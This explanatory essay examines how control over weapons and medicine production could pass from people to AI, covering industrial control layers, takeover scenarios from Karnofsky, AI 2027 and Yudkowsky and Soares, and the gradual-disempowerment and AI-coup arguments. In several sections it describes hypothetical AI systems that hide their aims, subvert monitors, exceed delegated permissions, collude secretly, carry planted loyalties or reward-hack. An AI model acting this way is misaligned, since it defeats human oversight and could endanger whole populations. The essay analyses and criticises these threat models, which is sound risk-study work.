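# AI control of the machines that make weapons and medicines

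## What it means to control a factory or a laboratory

Factories that make weapons, plants that make medicines and laboratories that synthesise biological and chemical materials all depend on software to run their machines. Most of that software is the kind of automatic controller that engineers have put on production lines for decades. Since the early 2020s, companies have begun to add general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Some researchers fear that control over what these places make, how they make it and for whom could pass from people to AI systems, either because an AI takes control or because people gradually give it away. Others expect engineering safeguards and law to keep people in charge. To follow this dispute, readers need some idea of how a plant works and of the different things participants mean by "control".

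### The four production decisions

Every product involves four decisions: what to make, which recipe or design to use, how to run the machines, and whether to release the product and to whom.

The airframe of a military drone, for example, is the shell of carbon fibre and metal that carries the engine and electronics. A defence ministry decides what the plant makes when it signs a contract for a number of aircraft. The company's design engineers set the shape, materials and tolerances, and once the customer has accepted the design, nobody on the shop floor may alter it without a formal change. Manufacturing engineers decide how the machines run by writing the cutting paths for the milling machines and the heating schedule for the autoclave, a pressurised oven that hardens the carbon fibre. Inspectors then measure the finished part, and the customer's representative accepts it. If the buyer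 is abroad, a government usually has to license the export.

When a company makes a blood-pressure tablet, for example, managers choose the product and the quantity, but they may sell only what a medicines regulator has authorised. Development scientists work out the recipe, which goes into the file that the regulator approves, so changing an ingredient or a process step later may require the regulator's consent. Process engineers set the ranges within which the mixer and the tablet press may run, and operators work inside those ranges. The quality unit has the legal authority to approve a batch for release or reject it under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making, testing and documenting medicines.

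Different people make these decisions, and some of them don't work for the company. An AI that ran every machine in the tablet plant would still make only one of the four decisions. A laboratory has the same four on a smaller scale: which molecule to make, which protocol to follow, how to run the instruments, and who gets the vial. In an autonomous laboratory, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, the software already partly decides what to make.

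### From the machine to the business office

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers and software that runs the physical machinery in a plant. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in a 2023 guide to the security of such systems. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch. On a tablet press, the sensor might measure how hard the punches press the powder. If the force rises, there is too much powder in the die, and the controller reduces the fill.

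Loops also nest, with the output of one providing the set point of another, and they repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. People cannot reliably keep up with the fastest loops, which is one reason NIST gives for automating them. In a modern plant, people control the set point and the rule that the controller follows, but nobody decides each correction to the powder fill.

Engineers arrange the rest of the plant in layers above the single loop, and they usually describe these layers with the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the model and gives examples of AI at each layer.

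| Layer | In a tablet plant | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Force sensor, powder feeder | Source of data for training models |
| Programmable controllers | The controller that trims the powder fill | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| Supervisory software for one line | The press operator's screen and alarms | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
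| Site-wide software, including manufacturing execution software | The program that turns an order into instructions for machines and workers and records each step | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| Business planning | The system that schedules next month's batches and buys ingredients | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically sit in the lower layers and language models in the business layers, often working on data that the plant has exported. This keeps the least predictable software away from the valves, but software in the business layers can still change what a plant makes without controlling the machines directly. A batch entered in the planning system becomes an instruction in the manufacturing execution software and then a set point at the press. How freely software can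 change production this way varies from plant to plant. NIST notes that many modern control systems are linked to the company's business network, but it says the link is there to let the business side see production. Such a link doesn't necessarily carry commands, and in many plants a person stands between the schedule and the machine.

Where a process can kill someone, engineers add a safety interlock, a separate device that stops the machine when a reading passes a limit, whatever the main controller commands. NIST describes the more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system, as a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state. Engineers keep these safeguards separate from the main controller because they have to work when it fails. If the autoclave's controller and its interlock relied on the same pressure sensor, one broken sensor could let the pressure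 climb and also disable the interlock. Plants traditionally gave the safety system no connection to the other controls. Some newer designs let the two exchange information, which helps operators but gives up the complete separation. Those designs must still meet the same international standard. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

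But interlocks respond only to conditions such as pressure, temperature or an open guard door. They don't stop a plant from making the wrong compound at a safe temperature, or a drone factory from filling an order that no government placed.

### Fixed automation, trained models and agents

"Automated" covers very different kinds of machinery. Fixed automation repeats what a person programmed. A welding robot moves its torch along the same path every time, even if the part is missing, unless someone has fitted a sensor to check. General Motors ran into the limits of fixed automation in the 1980s, when its chairman, Roger Smith, tried to build a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, with no people in it. The robots could not distinguish one car model from another or fit bumpers properly, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, and the company eventually closed the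 plant. Robots have since become easier to redeploy. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, switched machines from fitting iPhone home buttons to installing microchips, but this is still fixed automation because a person wrote the new program.

A trained model learns a relation from data and uses it to adjust a process. On the tablet press, it might predict the tablet's hardness from the powder's moisture and use that prediction to adjust the force. No engineer wrote the rule it applies, and it can become less accurate when the process drifts from its training data. It can only move one setting up or down within a range.

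A general-purpose AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, writes a plan and issues commands to other software. To make up a production shortfall, it might reschedule a line, order ingredients and rewrite a machine's program. CISA points out that language models can fabricate plausible data and, because developers usually build in some randomness, do not always produce the same output from the same input. How much an agent can do in a plant depends at least as much on its permissions as on its intelligence. An agent can only give advice if it is limited to reading plant data, but it makes production decisions once it can write schedules or set points.

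Many plants called "automated" have only the fixed kind. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million working industrial robots in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. The count does not separate machines that replay a program from those guided by a trained model, so it does not give the exact share of each. The Economist judged in January 2026 that Smith's vision was still far ahead of reality at most factories. The factory that adjusts itself to changes in demand was then still experimental. Rockwell Automation, an American equipment maker, was piloting the idea at one small site in Singapore.

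### What people would lose

Writers on AI risk often warn of "loss of control" without defining control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. In the armed forces, control means a commander's authority over subordinate units, and in engineering it means manipulating an input to make an output behave as desired. Chin and colleagues propose a broader definition, "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". They argue that this requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the process; and parts of the organisation whose goals do not conflict. By this definition, people control a factory when they can make the four production decisions, change their minds, and reliably get what they decided on.

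*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from the study of industrial accidents. In that field, a controller, human or automatic, keeps a system within a set of safety constraints, and control has failed when the system moves outside them. This can happen even when every component is working as its makers intended. The paper also gives two official definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

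These definitions classify practical cases differently. Suppose a faulty scheduling model wrecks an insulin plant's production plan and patients go short for a month. Staff can switch the model off at any time, so under the European definition nobody has lost control. For Chin and colleagues, the company and its patients have lost control because they could not get what they set out to get, even though the AI gained nothing. For Barrett and colleagues, the answer depends on whether steady supply was among the plant's constraints. If an agent instead ran the plant perfectly but nobody could shut it down, the European definition would count that as a loss of control immediately. Chin and colleagues would see the problem as the owners' inability to set a new goal, even if they have not yet wanted one. There is also a dispute over whether losing control is a harm in itself or only a dangerous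 condition that may lead to harm.

A drawback of the broad definition is that it also covers floods and strikes, since these can stop people from getting what they want. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time. The definition still seems the better starting point for production, because what matters to a patient is whether the insulin arrives. Whether anyone can redirect or stop the AI is a narrower question that needs a separate answer.

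A person in control of a plant normally has formal authority, the practical ability to intervene, and an understanding of what the plant is doing. Formal authority is the right to decide, such as the quality unit's right to reject a batch. Practical ability to intervene means having a switch that works and time to reach it. A person can easily have one of the three without the others. A night-shift technician can cut the power to a line without any authority to cancel an order. A quality manager may have full authority but see only a summary that software prepared. Chin and colleagues cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The pilots had the authority and the controls but no reliable reading of their speed. Understanding can also decay slowly. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe operators whose mental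 picture of a process goes out of date as the process changes, with nothing visibly wrong until some event exposes the gap.

### Why weapons and medicines

Losing control of a furniture factory would be a commercial problem, but losing control of a factory that makes weapons or medicines could also endanger people. Decisions about what an arms plant makes, and for whom, affect who can coerce whom. With medicines, the danger is more that people depend on them. Someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin dies within days or weeks, and a contaminated or mislabelled batch can harm people who have no way to check it.

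The two industries also overlap. Nitroglycerin is both an explosive and a heart medicine. Chlormethine, an early cancer drug, is a nitrogen mustard that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts as a warfare agent. Fermenters and synthesis equipment that produce vaccines and drugs can, with other inputs, produce pathogens and toxins. Whether the output of such equipment heals or kills depends on the recipe used and who receives the product, and no safety interlock controls either.

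### Delegation and seizure

People could lose control over production through delegation or seizure. In delegation, people let an automated system make a decision that people made before. In seizure, an AI system gains command of machinery that nobody authorised it to run. Barrett and colleagues report two similar distinctions from the wider literature. One is between active loss of control, where an AI undermines its overseers, and passive loss, where people stop overseeing it. The other is between a quick, decisive takeover and a slow accumulation of weaknesses. Seizure is active, and most writers picture it as quick, while delegation tends to be passive and slow. But seizure could be slow if an AI extended its access over months, and delegation could be quick if a board of directors handed over a whole plant in an afternoon.

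Delegating a decision to software is not in itself a loss of control. A company that lets software set the compression force on its tablet press can take that decision back the next day if someone there still knows how to set it. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose such manual skills. The company would then still have the authority to set the force itself but would no longer know how.

Delegation can also make seizure easier, because an AI does not have to steal permissions that people have already granted it. For example, an agent authorized to schedule production might find that its password also opens the recipe database, and change a recipe. This would be seizure, because its owners delegated only the scheduling.

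## The view that an AI could use production to overpower people

In the most alarming account of automated production, delegation leads to seizure. People build factories and laboratories that software can run, leave more and more of the running to AI, and discover too late that the AI had aims of its own. The argument behind this account has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would want resources and would want to avoid being shut down.
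2. Software alone can neither defend nor maintain itself, because it runs on chips, electricity and buildings that people supply and can switch off.
3. An AI that controlled physical production could make its own defences, its own spare parts and machines to replace human workers.
4. Governments and companies will build production that AI can run, for their own reasons.
5. So a misaligned AI would not have to conquer any factories. It could behave well and wait until people handed them over.

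Saying that an AI "wants" an outcome means here that its behaviour reliably steers towards that outcome. The argument doesn't require the AI to feel anything. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise hold in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI could cause a catastrophe without consciousness or hostility.

### Three versions of the story

Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of this view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. If training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age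 population.

All those copies would sit in data centres that people could attack or switch off, so Karnofsky thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories and build military equipment. They might persuade, enrich or threaten human allies, who would acquire the property in their own names. This could make the danger hard for the authorities to detect.

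*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments provide the factories. In its "race" ending, a misaligned AI called Agent-5, far more capable than any human expert, is advising the American government by 2028. It convinces the armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and officials waive the usual rules. Agent-5 directs human construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The two AIs then secretly agree to merge into a joint successor, and disguise the bargain as a peace agreement. In 2030 that successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

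Inside those zones the AI makes all four production decisions. It plans what to build, draws up the designs and manages the work, and the generals have put aside their discomfort at taking people out of the loop. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this as one possible future, and they also wrote a "slowdown" ending in which people stay in control.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes smaller and better hidden factories. As The Spectator retells the story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers, gathers devoted human followers and funds organised criminals to work for it. It also steers gambling winnings to someone whose money then pays for a robotics and biological laboratory in a remote barn. Sable progresses from there to factories for microscopic machines and no longer needs people.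 It relies much more on hired helpers and new technology than on governments that choose to automate. The claim that people will hand production over to AI comes mainly from Karnofsky and *AI 2027*.

### What weapons, biology and medicines would each add

Karnofsky argues that weapons would give an AI military force. He expects that people would hesitate to attack an AI headquarters with enough destructive power, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He also suggests that AIs could help people unwittingly manufacture robots with hidden back doors. A factory could then arm the AI while filling every order to specification, because the back door would be part of the design.

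Weapons are used surprisingly little in *AI 2027*, though drones kill the survivors at the end. The arms race mostly gives both governments a reason to build the zones, and most of the new capacity goes into making more factories.

Biological production could let an AI harm people on a large scale without an army. Biological production is decisive in *AI 2027*, while Karnofsky lists it as one option among several. But a biological attack would kill the people who keep the AI's power stations running, so an AI that planned to outlive them would first need robots to replace them. In the summary of *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only after it has enough robots. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, proposes a similar order, in which an AI takes over a country, builds robotic infrastructure and then releases biological weapons.

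Medicines could give an AI leverage over the people who need them, but neither Karnofsky nor *AI 2027* argues for this. In *AI 2027*, new medicines arrive every week and most diseases become curable, which fits its story of people trusting the AI more each year. Karnofsky says that AIs could use threats to recruit allies. Threatening to withhold insulin would be one example, though he doesn't mention medicines.

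The case for leverage seems weaker than the case for force. An AI that stopped shipments would reveal itself, and its leverage would last only until people restarted the plants by hand or found another supplier. It would last longer if nobody remembered how to run the plants, or if switching off the AI would interrupt the supply.

### Would a misaligned AI want factories?

Karnofsky leaves this question aside. He assumes that people have somehow built AIs that want to overthrow them, and asks what would happen next.

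*AI 2027* proposes that training could lead a model to acquire information and resources for their own sake. Acquiring them, and impressing supervisors, helps with nearly all of the long and varied tasks that developers train the model to do. At first the model does these things to be a better assistant. That extra step of reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. In the scenario, individual copies of an earlier model, Agent-4, do not mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time, but the collective of copies protects itself, much as a company does. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would have.

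Part of their evidence comes from OpenAI, whose researchers caught models writing "let's hack" in their reasoning and then cheating the grading system during training. This shows that training can produce strategies that developers did not intend, but cheating on a test is very different from trying to acquire factories. Sienicki and Sienicki also cite a 2021 mathematical result by Turner and colleagues, who showed that the best possible strategies in some models of decision-making tend to gain power or keep options open. The result does not establish that a trained AI would follow such a strategy.

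Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls their thesis unproven and says they leave open how difficult alignment is, among other questions. The premise is plausible for some future systems, but nobody has shown that it holds in general. The rest of the argument depends on it, because an AI with no aim of overpowering people could run every arms plant in a country without planning to use them against anyone.

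### What software cannot do for itself

Defending software is easier than maintaining it. Karnofsky describes three tactics that don't require a factory. An AI might copy itself to other servers, pose as a customer renting computers, or falsify a company's records to show that its machines are being used for company business.

Hardware wears out, however. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep increasing its own population after every human had died. It would need mines, power plants, chip factories and robots to operate them. Cotra and Lee discuss when an AI might become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview published by the magazine Asterisk. Cotra argues that an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency before it could drive humanity extinct. This is probably the best reason to think that production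 matters to the takeover argument.

But control of one factory would not make an AI self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that so much of the skill lies in what particular workers know about particular machines. A drone factory, likewise, could not keep producing without its suppliers of chips and motors. An AI that seized it would have weapons but no way to replace its own failing servers, so the premise about physical production holds only if the AI controls a large network of mines, plants and transport.

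### Why people might build it anyway

Karnofsky thinks profit alone would lead people to use AI throughout the economy, perhaps in direct control of robots and weapons. *AI 2027* adds military rivalry as another motive.

Lee doubts that profit leads to physical automation so readily. Six years before the interview he visited Starship, whose small robots deliver lunch along pavements, and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin margins are part of the reason. Cotra replies that chip factories differ because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Arms production may also depend less on margins, since a ministry that wants more drones than its workforce can build might pay for automation that no private buyer would fund.

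A bigger gap in this premise is that the reasons governments and companies have for automating factories are not reasons to put all of them under one AI. Rival owners of a drone plant, a vaccine plant and a chip factory would probably use different systems and try to keep them apart. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs cooperated against them, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Neither work shows that separate systems could cooperate reliably and in secret, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that even instances of the same model may coordinate poorly.

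### What would have to fail while the AI waited

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still shut it down, so it gathers authority instead. Its successor waits even longer because more power makes success more certain. Karnofsky compares AIs that wait like this to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could rely on them, because revolutions also turn quickly from quiet to open fighting.

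Waiting also gives people time to notice and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible path from a misaligned AI to human extinction or another permanent loss, in which six barriers fail. They stress that this sequence is only an illustration. Some barriers can operate together, and some routes to disaster bypass one or more of them. All six fail in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

| Barrier | What its failure means | How it fails in *AI 2027* |
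|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI's behaviour departs from what its designers intended | Training rewards success at tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check it |
| Evaluation | Tests miss the danger, or people misread or override the results | Tests are shorter and simpler than real work, so Agent-4 recognises them |
| Containment | Permissions or human go-betweens let the AI affect the outside world | The company gives Agent-5 more freedom over power plants, products and defence research |
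| Governance | The people in charge allow an unsafe deployment | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| Intervention | Nobody stops the harm in time | The AI subverts its monitors, and later its robots could defeat any resistance |
| Preservation or recovery | Too little survives to restore a human future | Drones hunt down the few survivors |

Production matters most to the last few barriers. Giving an AI control of factories weakens containment, and the weapons they make could defeat an attempt to intervene. A robot workforce would let the AI keep operating even if people never recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that operators may weaken containment simply because broad access is useful or convenient.

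The chance that all six barriers fail depends on whether the failures are independent. If each barrier failed one time in three, independently of the others, all six would fail only once in 729 cases. Sienicki and Sienicki give no such probabilities, and they warn against assuming independence. In *AI 2027*, one early failure makes several later ones more likely, because the suspect AI runs the company's cybersecurity, and its successor largely designs the monitoring system and shapes the evidence that reaches the oversight committee. Inspectors who had their own instruments and did not rely on the AI's reports would be a more independent barrier.

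Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. With slightly simplified symbols, they write the total probability of a permanent loss as P(C) × (1 − Q) + R, where P(C) is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the probability that people then avoid permanent loss, and R is the probability of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. A violent takeover belongs in the first term. Medicine plants that people can still run by hand might raise Q, which would reduce the total risk even if the plants did nothing to prevent an attack.

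### The objection that such an AI would not need factories

An AI that could deceive governments for years might be able to take over without industrial production. In *AI 2027*, officials accept almost all of Agent-5's recommendations before the special zones exist. Cotra can also imagine a path to self-sufficiency other than robots, in which very advanced AI directs people and machines in laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying devices. If a takeover happened in one of these ways, guards at arms plants and medicine factories would be in the wrong places.

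One reply is that the alternative depends on technology nobody has built. An AI without it would have to use ordinary machines, so a less inventive AI would depend more on factories. Karnofsky wrote his version for AIs with roughly human abilities.

This reply seems right, but it narrows the argument considerably. Factories matter most for an AI that is clever enough to hide its aims for years but not clever enough to invent technology that makes heavy industry unnecessary. It is unclear how long AI would stay in that range, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far beyond human ability could discover radically new technology. Even Sable begins with a laboratory that someone else pays for, so the suppliers of equipment to small laboratories may deserve as much attention as the owners of large plants.

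### The objection that it would depend on people for years

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI which killed the people who run the electricity grid and make computer chips would destroy the system that sustains it. The AI could not be confident of doing their jobs itself without testing whether it could recreate the whole supply chain. Better robot hands would reduce this risk to the AI but not remove it, since most people have working hands and still could not run a chip factory.

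Estimates of how long this dependence would last differ widely. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never arrives.

Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that an AI's dependence on people would only delay a takeover, or that the AI might rule people instead of killing them. Cotra describes workers with cameras and earpieces who carry out an AI's instructions without understanding the work. Lee agrees that a society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse.

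Millions of workers could strike, which would be a serious problem for the AI. It would need some hold over them, and control of medicines would matter most here, although Cotra and Lee do not discuss this.

The testing problem offers less protection than it first appears to. A company that wants a lights-out factory, one that can run for long periods with nobody on the production floor, will test whether the factory can do this and fix whatever goes wrong, so the AI would not have to arrange a secret trial. Testing the whole chain from mine to data centre would be much harder because many different firms own parts of it. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work and someone still has to be on site for the rest.

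## The view that control can be lost without a hostile AI

People could lose control of a factory even if every AI in it did what its owners wanted. Some writers fear gradual delegation, in which competition pushes companies and governments to hand over one decision after another until nobody can take them back. Others fear concentration, in which automation lets a few people act without others' cooperation, and everyone else loses control. Neither argument depends on an AI wanting factories for itself, the least certain premise of the takeover argument.

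### How delegation could become permanent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the general form of the delegation argument. Economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human work and thought. A company needs staff, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI outcompetes people in almost every role, that reason weakens. Institutions could then gradually stop meeting people's needs, even if no AI seeks power.

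Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar "erosion of control" in companies and armed forces. In a factory it would have four steps:

1. A plant that lets AI make decisions works faster or more cheaply, and wins orders.
2. Its rivals find that human review is slowing them down, so they cut it.
3. People lose the skills that the AI has replaced, and the company scraps its older equipment and methods.
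4. Switching the AI off would now halt production, at a cost that nobody is willing to pay.

No one ever decides to surrender authority. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that each step looks sensible when someone takes it, because it saves time or money. They compare the result to the power grid, which a country cannot shut off without enormous damage.

The third step can also reinforce the second. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2026 paper in which Subramanyam Sahoo treats lost skill as a cause of further delegation. People delegate more because they are slower than the AI, and then they get worse at the work, which makes the next handover harder to resist. The essay accepts this link but disagrees with Sahoo about when the decline begins.

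### Two rival drone makers

Suppose two companies sell drones to the same defence ministry during a war, and every 14 days the enemy finds a new way to jam them. Each company has an AI that can redesign the radio in one day. Engineers at the first company spend six days checking the new design before the plant builds it. The second company lets the AI approve its own design and starts production at once. If retooling takes no time, the first company can supply drones that resist the latest jamming for 7 days in every 14, and the second for 13.

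As AI speeds up redesign, human review accounts for more of the total delay. Six days of checking is one-sixth of the delay when human designers take 30 days for a redesign, but six-sevenths when an AI takes one day. Review then becomes the obvious place to save time, even though the engineers work as fast as before.

The first company will probably shorten its check of changes to a day, and later only look quickly at a sample of them. Its experienced engineers move to other jobs, and their replacements have never designed a radio without the AI. Suppliers connect their own software to the AI's production schedule. If the designs later turn out to have a serious flaw, the ministry can order both companies to go back to human design, but its drones would then be obsolete for months in the middle of a war.

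The ministry could prevent this. As the only customer, it could demand the six-day check from both companies, and neither would lose orders to the other. But the ministry is competing with the enemy's army, and the rule would leave it without up-to-date drones for six days in every 14. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, which leaves governments little choice. They also recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and make more drones at home. They want people to keep meaningful control over military command, a problem they say has no purely technical fix. Their advice on weapons may be right for a state with armed rivals, but it adds to the pressure they warn about.

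Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply Kulveit's argument to armed forces in general. They expect military leaders to conclude that refusing a superior AI system would be irresponsible. As a remedy, they suggest that each country insist that its *adversaries* keep people in control. In the drone example, neither army would fall behind if both kept the six-day check.

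Such a deal would be hard to verify. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI systems. An inspector at a drone plant could find an engineer's signature on every design and still not know whether the engineer had read any of them.

The example depends on the war, because in peacetime a ministry may take years to agree a contract, and six days of checking would hardly matter. Delegation in arms plants therefore seems most likely to become permanent during a war, or when a government thinks one is close.

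### Two makers of the same tablet

Now suppose two companies make the same generic drug, a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. They compete mainly on price. Neither can rush out a better recipe, because the regulator may have to approve the change, or save money by abolishing its quality unit. The regulator limits what both companies can do, as the ministry could have done for drones, but it doesn't have to worry about an enemy army.

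But the rule has to bind every seller. If a foreign plant that regulators rarely inspect can sell into the same market, careful review becomes a disadvantage again.

Competition can also weaken the review without changing the rule that requires it. Suppose two companies each make 200 batches a month. One employs ten people, who each read the full records for 20 batches. The other employs two people, who each approve 100 batches from summaries written by an AI. Both companies have a quality unit and a signature on every batch, but the second has lower costs. An inspector might object that two people are too few, but that judgement about staffing would be much harder to enforce than the requirement for a signature.

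Regulators have little control over which medicines a company makes, and they usually cannot force it to keep making one. Suppose the only two makers of an old antibiotic let software plan production and tell it to drop products with poor margins. The antibiotic's price falls, and both systems drop it in the same quarter. Each system followed its owner's instructions, and nobody decided that patients should go without the drug. Human managers can cause a shortage in the same way, but AI could make it happen faster and leave each company with nobody who remembers why the product mattered.

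Buyers also differ in how much they know about production. A defence ministry is closely involved in designing and accepting its drones, so it can see much of what happens in the plant. A hospital that orders tablets knows the price and the delivery date, but relies on the regulator to know how the batch was reviewed.

The harm from withdrawal also has a different source. If a regulator stops one of two tablet makers, the other must double its output or patients will go short, and a regulator that foresees this may hesitate. It could act at once if there were ten makers. For medicines, then, the number of independent suppliers probably matters more than how much AI each uses. Fujimoto and Benz have a related worry about public health, that an AI system that scans hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak could become a single point of dependence, even though reliable monitoring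 may need a diverse set of experts.

### Whether owners, courts and customers would allow it

A plant's owners seem to have every reason to stop this process. Shareholders can dismiss managers, courts can enforce contracts and award damages, and customers can buy elsewhere. One critic in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that companies already work largely for their shareholders, most of whom know little about the business. He would expect shareholders to be rich rather than powerless if AI ran the companies. Managers also have a selfish reason to resist, because losing control of a plant is bad for them, and they can see that without coordinating with anyone.

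One co-author replied that he has little idea what the companies he owns shares in are doing, and that many chief executives do not understand most of what happens in theirs. Defenders of the argument also point to the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how much it collects or who spends it. Critics answer that the history of the monarchy looks more like seizure than gradual delegation, since Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament later drove out James II.

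Owners keep their formal authority in most versions of the delegation argument, but they may lack the understanding to use it or a workable alternative to the AI. Still, an owner whose profits collapse has a strong reason to hire engineers and rebuild the lost skills, even if it takes years. The objection is therefore stronger against a permanent loss of control than a temporary one, though even a temporary loss could kill patients who need a particular drug.

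Other critics doubt that any of this would happen if AI systems reliably did what their designers intended, because a plant manager could ask the AI what will go wrong and how to prevent it. One reply in the same discussion is that people's wishes conflict. A manager may want record output this quarter and also a workforce that can run the plant without AI in ten years. An AI that helps with the more urgent wish is still following instructions. The drone example suggests a simpler reply. The manager may understand the danger and cut the checks anyway, because otherwise a rival would get the order.

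Earlier automation is another reason to doubt this view. Drug companies did not lose control of their tablet presses when software took over the fine adjustments. Machines took over most weaving and telephone switching without leaving people powerless. Workers replaced by looms could move to work that machines could not do, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could compete with people in almost every role, including deciding what the machines are for. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect automation to hit whole sectors at once and to replace managers as well.

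This difference is real, but it lies in the future, and the power-grid comparison doesn't settle whether people have lost control. A country cannot switch off its grid without serious harm, yet people still decide whom the grid serves and which power stations to build. The harm a shutdown would do is evidence that people depend on a system. To show that they have lost control of it, one would also have to show that they cannot change what it does while it is running.

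### Production that needs fewer people's consent

The concentration argument assumes the opposite, that the people at the top will remain firmly in charge. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize power even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers. AI could change this in three ways, each with a counterpart in arms production.

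A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader. An arms plant run by such systems would fill the leader's illegal orders as readily as legal ones. Someone inside an AI company could also build a secret loyalty into the AI that controls military robots. The robots would pass every test and be approved by the plant's inspectors, then later obey someone else in a coup. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons that nobody else has.

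Human workers can obstruct all this by refusing to take part, as dockers in east London did in May 1920, when Poland was at war with Soviet Russia. They were loading a ship called the Jolly George. *Munitions for Poland* (1920), a cable from London in the Waikato Times, lists aeroplanes, guns and ammunition in the cargo. The dockers stopped work when they learned that it was going to Poland. Coal heavers refused to fuel the ship, and the dockers' district union secretary backed them, according to Arming All Sides' *Hands Off Russia*. The owners agreed to take the weapons off and carry only general cargo, and the dockers went back to work. *When dockers and railwaymen said no* (2019) confirms that the ship sailed without armaments.

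The dockers could do this because they knew where the cargo was going and because the owners could not load the ship without them. Automated production would weaken both conditions. A technician who services milling machines in a fully automated factory may never learn what the parts are for or who ordered them. Since the machines keep running during a walkout, the managers have time to find replacements.

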